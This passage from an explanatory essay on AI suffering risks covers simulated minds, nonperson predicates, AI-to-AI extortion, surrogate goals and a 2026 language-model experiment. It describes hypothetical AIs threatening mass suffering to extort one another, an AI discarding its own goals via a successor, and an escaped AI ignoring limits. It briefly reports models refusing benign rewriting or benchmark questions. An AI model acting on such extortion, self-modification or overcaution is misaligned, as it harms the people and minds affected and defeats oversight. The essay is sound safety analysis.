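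Saad describes another reason to rerun evolution, which is to check whether humanlike creatures could easily have ended up with different moral beliefs. A civilisation could therefore cause enormous suffering while researching ethics.

### Choosing the number of runs

Indifference to suffering can increase the number of simulations an AI runs. Suppose the nth run is worth 100/n to the AI and uses computing power worth 1. An indifferent AI continues as long as the next run is worth at least as much as the computing power it uses, so it makes 100 runs. If the AI also counts the suffering in each run as a loss of 4, it needs each run to be worth at least 5 and stops after 20. Those 20 runs still provide about 69% of the total value of the 100, because the AI learns the most from the early runs.

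If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, so that a run costs 0.01, the indifferent AI makes 10,000 runs. The AI that counts the suffering against each run makes 24, and would make at most 25 even if computing were free. The numbers are illustrative, but as computing gets cheaper, only concern for the victims limits how many the AI creates, as long as extra runs keep some value.

### Does prediction need so much detail?

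The weakest step in the argument is the inference that better prediction would lead to a model detailed enough to be sentient. The astronomers' model of Uranus in Yudkowsky's analogy included the planet's mass and position but not its weather, because weather didn't affect the orbit. People are harder to predict than planets, and more of what happens inside them affects what they do, but a good model of a person could still leave out most of it.

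Existing AI systems suggest the same conclusion. Saad cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers filled a virtual social world with 25 characters run by ChatGPT, without simulating anybody's brain. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, plans with a tree search, learning to predict only what it needs to choose a move rather than reconstructing the board at each step.

Saad argues that even a superintelligence would have too little computing power to predict a society from fundamental physics, so it would need approximations, and simulations are often good ones. This is a fair reason to expect simulations, but limited computing power is also a reason to keep them coarse.

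Detailed simulations are more useful when the AI has a lot of computing power and needs a very accurate answer. Suppose it wants to estimate the probability of an outcome, and the true figure is about 50%. A coarse model uses 1 unit of computing power per run but is always off by 3 percentage points. A detailed model doesn't have this bias but uses 10,000 units per run. With 100,000 units, the AI can do only 10 detailed runs, which leaves a typical error of 16 points, so the coarse model is much better. With 100 million units, it can do 10,000 detailed runs, and the typical error falls to half a point. These numbers are also illustrative. The AI could do better still by using a few detailed runs to correct the coarse model, which would mean far fewer victims.

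An AI would sometimes not need a simulation. It could learn most of human psychology by observing the billions of people who already exist and reading the enormous written record people have left. It can't watch a million planets evolve, so it would have a stronger reason to simulate evolution.

The case for detailed simulation is strongest when the AI wants to learn about the details themselves. In Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, the brain emulation, her makers put copies of her in virtual worlds and give them apparent opportunities to collude or overthrow humanity. This stage lasts about 10 billion subjective years. A rough model of Emma would not be enough, because her makers want to know how this particular mind behaves. An AI testing a successor, or a new design for its workers, would have the same reason to simulate the mind in detail.

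Yudkowsky also doubts that making a model coarse rules out sentience. Parts that represent things only abstractly are still working parts, and a system of them might be sentient. He asks how anyone could know that it isn't. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that ordinary predictive models are likely to suffer.

### Can a simulation suffer?

The best-known objection is the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that a simulated brain need not produce a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) reject this view in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* and hold that sufficiently accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious. The usual reply to Searle is that simulating some processes reproduces them. A simulated calculator really adds, because adding is a matter of processing information. Whether this reply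 applies to pain depends on whether pain is also a matter of processing information.

Baumann uses a familiar thought experiment to show that it is more like addition. A person's neurons are replaced one at a time with computer chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and there is no obvious point at which their experience would stop. This supports the possibility of sentient machines, but it doesn't fully support the mindcrime argument, for two reasons. The chips are physically wired together like a brain, whereas a simulation might be a single processor updating a list of numbers. The thought experiment also covers only exact functional copies, while an AI's predictive models would mostly be simplified.

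Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so differences in wiring matter. Baumann lists the theory among those that allow artificial sentience, and it does allow sentience in suitably built machines. But its leading proponents think an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, even while perfectly simulating a human brain. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it separates consciousness from the psychological functions that explain why we talk about consciousness.

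They also claim that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Some readers will doubt this, but it matters little for the simulations in this section. The AI would learn nothing new from an exact repeat, so its runs would nearly always differ.

Saad roughly estimates a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible in the next century if nothing halts technological progress. If they do, he puts the chance that nobody runs them in large numbers at about 25%, and the chance that people run them in large numbers without realising that the minds are conscious at about 40%. The first two figures imply about a 45% chance that someone runs many of them. But his threshold for large numbers is thousands of simulations, each modelling at least tens of thousands of minds. That could be as few as tens of millions of minds, far from an astronomical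 number, and they might not be suffering.

### Safeguards

Yudkowsky proposes a test called a nonperson predicate, which the AI would apply to a computation before running it. The test returns either 0, meaning the computation is definitely not a person, or 1, meaning it might be. It may return 1 for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return 0 for a person. The AI could use several such tests and run any computation for which at least one returns 0.

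The test is attractive because it would not require a complete theory of consciousness, only enough of one to rule some things out. A version that returns 1 for everything is easy to write but useless, because it clears no models. A useful version would have to clear models good enough for the AI's work, and Yudkowsky admitted that he did not have such a test. It would also need to be extremely reliable. If an AI checked a trillion models of people and the test wrongly cleared one in a billion, it would let through a thousand simulated people. The developers could not simply ask the AI to devise the test because, as Yudkowsky noted in reply to a reader, the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious while working this out.

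A test for persons is also too narrow for preventing suffering. A simulated gazelle is not a person, so the test could correctly find no persons in a simulation of the entire history of animal life, even if the animals suffered. The AI would need a test for sentience, which is harder to design because researchers disagree about which animals are sentient.

A cruder safeguard would limit how detailed a model may be. Its designers would still have to guess where sentience begins, but they could set the limit well below their best guess and accept worse predictions. They would need a measure of detail other than computing power, since a large weather model may use more of it than a small mind. Someone would also have to enforce the limit. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that regulators may need to monitor an AI's private thoughts. A digital inspector could have full access, report whether it had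 found a crime, and then discard its memories. This might work for AIs that remain under human control, but an AI that had escaped control would keep to the limit only if it wanted to.

The third option is to run the simulation without the suffering. The AI could replace a creature's pain with a statistical rule about how injured animals behave, or end each run before the worst part. Bostrom and Shulman propose something similar for entertainment, where contented digital actors or unconscious mimics could play characters who suffer. They warn that an actor might imagine a character so vividly that the character actually suffered. An AI simulating a war could use mimics if it already knew how frightened soldiers behave, but not if it was running the simulation to find that out.

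Removing suffering also requires the AI to recognise it and to accept some loss of accuracy. In the earlier inequality, b is the value of the lost accuracy, and an AI with w at zero will accept no loss. Concern for suffering may not be enough, because, as Saad points out, an otherwise well-behaved AI might wrongly conclude that its subroutines were unconscious, or mistake their unpleasant experiences for pleasant ones.

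## Threats and deterrence that use suffering

An AI that cares about suffering can be threatened with it. Suppose one AI wants a star system controlled by a second AI that cares about suffering. The first AI could threaten to create a trillion minds in agony unless it gets the system. It need not care about suffering itself, as long as it knows the second AI would make concessions to prevent it. If the second AI cared only about paperclips, the first would threaten to destroy paperclips instead. This kind of s-risk therefore requires at least one powerful agent that cares about suffering, whereas workers and simulated minds are in most danger when no powerful agent does.

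Demanding the star system is extortion, which means using a threat to force a concession. If the first AI threatened to create the suffering only if the second attacked it, that would be deterrence, which means using a threat to prevent an act. Extortion can end after one concession, though conceding may invite further demands. Deterrence has to keep working for as long as the two sides remain rivals.

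A successful threat creates no suffering unless the threatener first hurts some minds to prove that it can. The danger is that a threat fails and the threatener then carries it out. Doing so is strange for a rational agent, since it uses up resources after the target has already refused to comply.

### Why rational agents might carry out threats

Political scientists have a similar puzzle about war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 20. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and argues that essentially two things can stop rational states from reaching one. States have private information about their strength and resolve,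 and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a deal, for example when one of them is growing stronger and will later want better terms.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies this account to AIs and adds a third cause, miscoordination, which includes incompatible commitments. In an example from a research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each build a successor that will never accept less than 60% of some resource. If there is a delay before either can check what the other has done, both may build one and find out too late that their demands total 120%.

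AIs might be better than states at avoiding the first two problems, because they could let an opponent inspect copies of them or jointly build a new AI whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why this might fail. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other. An AI in a race might not have time to become more transparent. And a whole civilisation's willingness to fight might be too complicated for anyone to verify. Neither ability solves the problem of incompatible commitments, and more credible commitments could make things worse by encouraging AIs to commit more often to carrying out threats.

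An AI might also carry out a threat to protect its reputation, since backing down after one refusal would make it harder to threaten anyone else. The theory shows that rational agents could carry out threats, but not how often they would, or that threatening suffering would take fewer resources than any other threat.

### A threat in numbers

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threat as a game with two moves. The target either concedes and loses R, or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat, in which case the target loses T, or does nothing. If the target knew that carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, it would always refuse. But it may suspect that the threatener would gain from following through, perhaps in reputation. The target concedes when R < p × T, where p is the probability that the threatener would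 gain.

Suppose the target loses 10 if it concedes and 100 if the threat is carried out. If it thinks the threatener is 20% likely to carry out the threat after a refusal, it expects to lose 20 on average by refusing, so it concedes. If it thinks the chance is only 5%, it expects to lose 5 on average by refusing, so it refuses. But if that estimate is right, the threatener will carry out the threat in one out of twenty such cases, and the full harm of 100 will occur even though neither side made a mistake.

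The threatener can respond to a sceptical target by threatening greater harm. If it threatens a harm of 300 and the chance that it carries out the threat stays at 5%, the target's expected loss from refusing rises to 15 and the target concedes again. Larger threats usually take more resources to carry out, which makes them less believable. But if the victims are simulated, an AI might need very few extra resources to add more of them, which is one way that threats could grow to the scale of an s-risk.

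### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an otherwise unimportant goal given to an agent so that opponents threaten that goal instead of what matters. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann credits the idea to a conversation with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about survival, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm in diameter, and Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

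With the numbers from the previous example, Alice counts the platinum sphere as a loss of 100. If she thinks Bob is 20% likely to make it, she concedes and loses 10, as before. If she thinks he is 5% likely to make it, she refuses, and at worst Bob makes the sphere. By her original values, her expected loss in this second case falls from 5 to 0. Bob is no worse off, because his threats work as often as they used to.

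Surrogate goals therefore don't stop extortion, and Alice still loses money to it. They also work only if she keeps taking threats seriously. If she started refusing at 20% because a sphere can't hurt her, Bob would go back to threatening her life.

The Center on Long-Term Risk classes surrogate goals as a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Another type is simulated conflict, in which agents that fail to reach a deal agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This would spare the real population, but a simulation detailed enough to contain sentient soldiers could recreate much of the suffering it was supposed to prevent.

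### What a surrogate goal requires

A surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's other goals. Alice chose a kind of sphere that almost never occurs naturally, so she can normally ignore it. Baumann prefers a dormant version, in which Alice cares about the spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat. But she would then have to reliably tell threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

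The new goal should also be separate from the old one. If Alice had chosen "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, a single death threat would target both. Even with the sphere, Bob might threaten both to make it and to kill her, to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can strengthen his threat by threatening a bigger one instead.

Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life, and she will be no better off than before. Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this requirement conflicts with non-interference. People usually learn what an agent values by watching what it does, and Alice does a great deal to stay alive but nothing to prevent platinum spheres. She could spend some money on preventing them to prove her sincerity, but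 that would be a waste by her original values. An AI might avoid this problem if others could inspect its goals directly.

Finally, the change should neither help nor hurt the threatener. If spheres are harder to make than death threats are to carry out, the change hurts Bob, and he might punish Alice to discourage others from making it. He would aim the punishment at her original goals, since she still holds those when she decides whether to change. If spheres are easier to make, extortion becomes more attractive. The balance could also shift later, for instance if mining advances made platinum cheap.

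Private information makes neutrality even harder to achieve, because Alice doesn't know exactly what Bob would gain or lose by carrying out each threat. In an example from Baumann's 2019 model, the threatener's payoff from carrying out each threat varies independently, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. If the two threats are equally attractive on average, the threatener threatens the surrogate goal only half the time. Making the surrogate threat more attractive by 2 units raises that to about 92%, but more than triples the target's expected loss in bargaining. For some targets, no surrogate goal would be worth adopting. The case for adopting one is strongest when an executed threat would be catastrophic, as in an s-risk.

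### Would the agent keep its new goal?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considers a similar patch and argues that it would fail. In his version, the designers make the AI regard a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it as the worst possible thing. The AI would notice that people would only produce such paper because the AI objects to it. The best way to prevent the paper would be to build a successor that doesn't mind it, so the AI would remove the surrogate goal. Alice has the same problem with her sphere. She could also protect herself from spheres by adopting yet another surrogate goal.

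Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes, for instance by caring about its new goals for their own sake. He doesn't think the objection is insurmountable, but he admits it isn't clear how to implement such a commitment, since an agent might later have good reasons to change its goals. He also says some agents wouldn't need to modify themselves. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the best policy for responding to situations and sticks to it, instead of recalculating in each one. If the best policy is to treat threats of spheres as seriously as threats of death, the agent does so.

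Yudkowsky suggests a different fix, which is to choose an event that would occasionally happen if the AI did not prevent it. The AI would then have a reason to keep the goal, because a successor without it would let the event happen. Prevention would take a little effort, which slightly breaks Baumann's rule of non-interference, but that effort would also give observers some evidence that the goal is real.

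The timing of a surrogate goal may matter too. An agent that sets its bargaining demands before adopting one could make them very aggressive, expecting to lose nothing if bargaining fails. Its opponents might anticipate this and refuse to cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether surrogate goals work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. It also warns that a sensible-looking safety rule, such as a ban on AIs changing their own values without human approval, could stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal when it needs one.

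### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published the first experimental test of surrogate goals, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

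The researchers compared four methods. In the simplest, they explained surrogate goals in a prompt and instructed the model to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples) to answer surrogate threats the way a model had answered the ordinary ones. The third method split the task into three prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten text without seeing the original. The fourth was the same but used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

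The researchers measured success by sampling each model's decision 20 times per scenario and comparing how often it gave in to each type of threat. To check that the models' decisions hadn't become sensitive to burning money in general, they also tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
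|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, more than 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on general benchmark scores, but Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some benchmarks with the simple prompt, apparently because it refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall. With GPT-3.5, however, that method produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model refused to rewrite many of the threats.

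These results show that a language model can treat two kinds of threat alike, which is the behaviour Alice needs. They don't show that threateners would switch targets, because no opponent chose what to threaten or had to be convinced that the surrogate goal was real. The models could only give in or refuse, and the threatened harms mostly came from everyday disputes. Even the models' starting behaviour was partly artificial, because the researchers wrote prompts to make the responses more varied and sensible. In early trials, some models had seemed never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026. An AI able to threaten astronomical suffering could probably understand the method and might be able to remove it.

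### Refusing every threat

A simpler defence is to commit never to give in. If threateners believe the commitment, they have nothing to gain from the target itself, and most should leave it alone. Unlike a surrogate goal, such a commitment would also protect the target's resources.

A policy of always refusing can lead to harm when someone makes a threat anyway. In the 20% case, the target loses 20 on average by refusing and 10 by conceding, so the policy benefits the target only if it prevents more than half of the threats. If it prevents three-quarters of them, the target's expected loss falls from 10 to 5, but all of that loss comes from executed threats, and none would have been executed if the target had conceded. A policy that is good for the target can therefore lead to more suffering, at least in the short run. In the long run, though, concessions give threateners more resources and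 more reason to try again.

Some threateners would carry out their threats to protect their reputation with other targets, and if two agents both commit to never backing down, their commitments are incompatible. Baumann adds that threateners might punish an agent for committing never to yield, just as they might punish it for adopting a surrogate goal that made their threats less profitable. He suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any such punishment is directed at the surrogate goal. An agent that ignored all threats would also ignore reasonable deterrents, such as a neighbour's promise to defend itself.

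### Giving an AI less to threaten

Some safety measures could make an AI easier to coerce. Sotala and Gloor propose research on fallback goals, which are simple goals that take over if an AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. A fallback goal of reducing suffering would give the AI strong reason to avoid harming its workers and simulated minds. But if there were several powerful AIs, the others could coerce it by creating, or threatening to create, enormous amounts of suffering. In the threat game, this goal makes T very large, so the AI would concede even to threats it thought unlikely to be carried out. Sotala and Gloor therefore advise choosing the fallback goal carefully.

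Yudkowsky instead recommends that early AIs have limited tasks and no complete description of human values. An AI with such a description could work out which outcomes humans would hate most, and an extortionist could threaten it with those. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Designers could give the same label, "bad", to death and to everything worse than death. A threat of mass torture would then affect the AI no more than a threat to kill people. This would also protect against an error that reversed the AI's goals, because the reversed goals wouldn't single out anything worse than death.

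This defence covers only the AI. A threatener could work out human values for itself and threaten the people in charge, who would still care about suffering. The AI would also have trouble avoiding unintended suffering, because it couldn't tell a design that makes a worker suffer from one that is merely defective. Yudkowsky's AI would avoid all effects on the world that its operators hadn't approved, which should keep its workforce small. But that rule might not apply to minds simulated inside its own computations, so the design that made the AI hard to blackmail could leave those minds unprotected.
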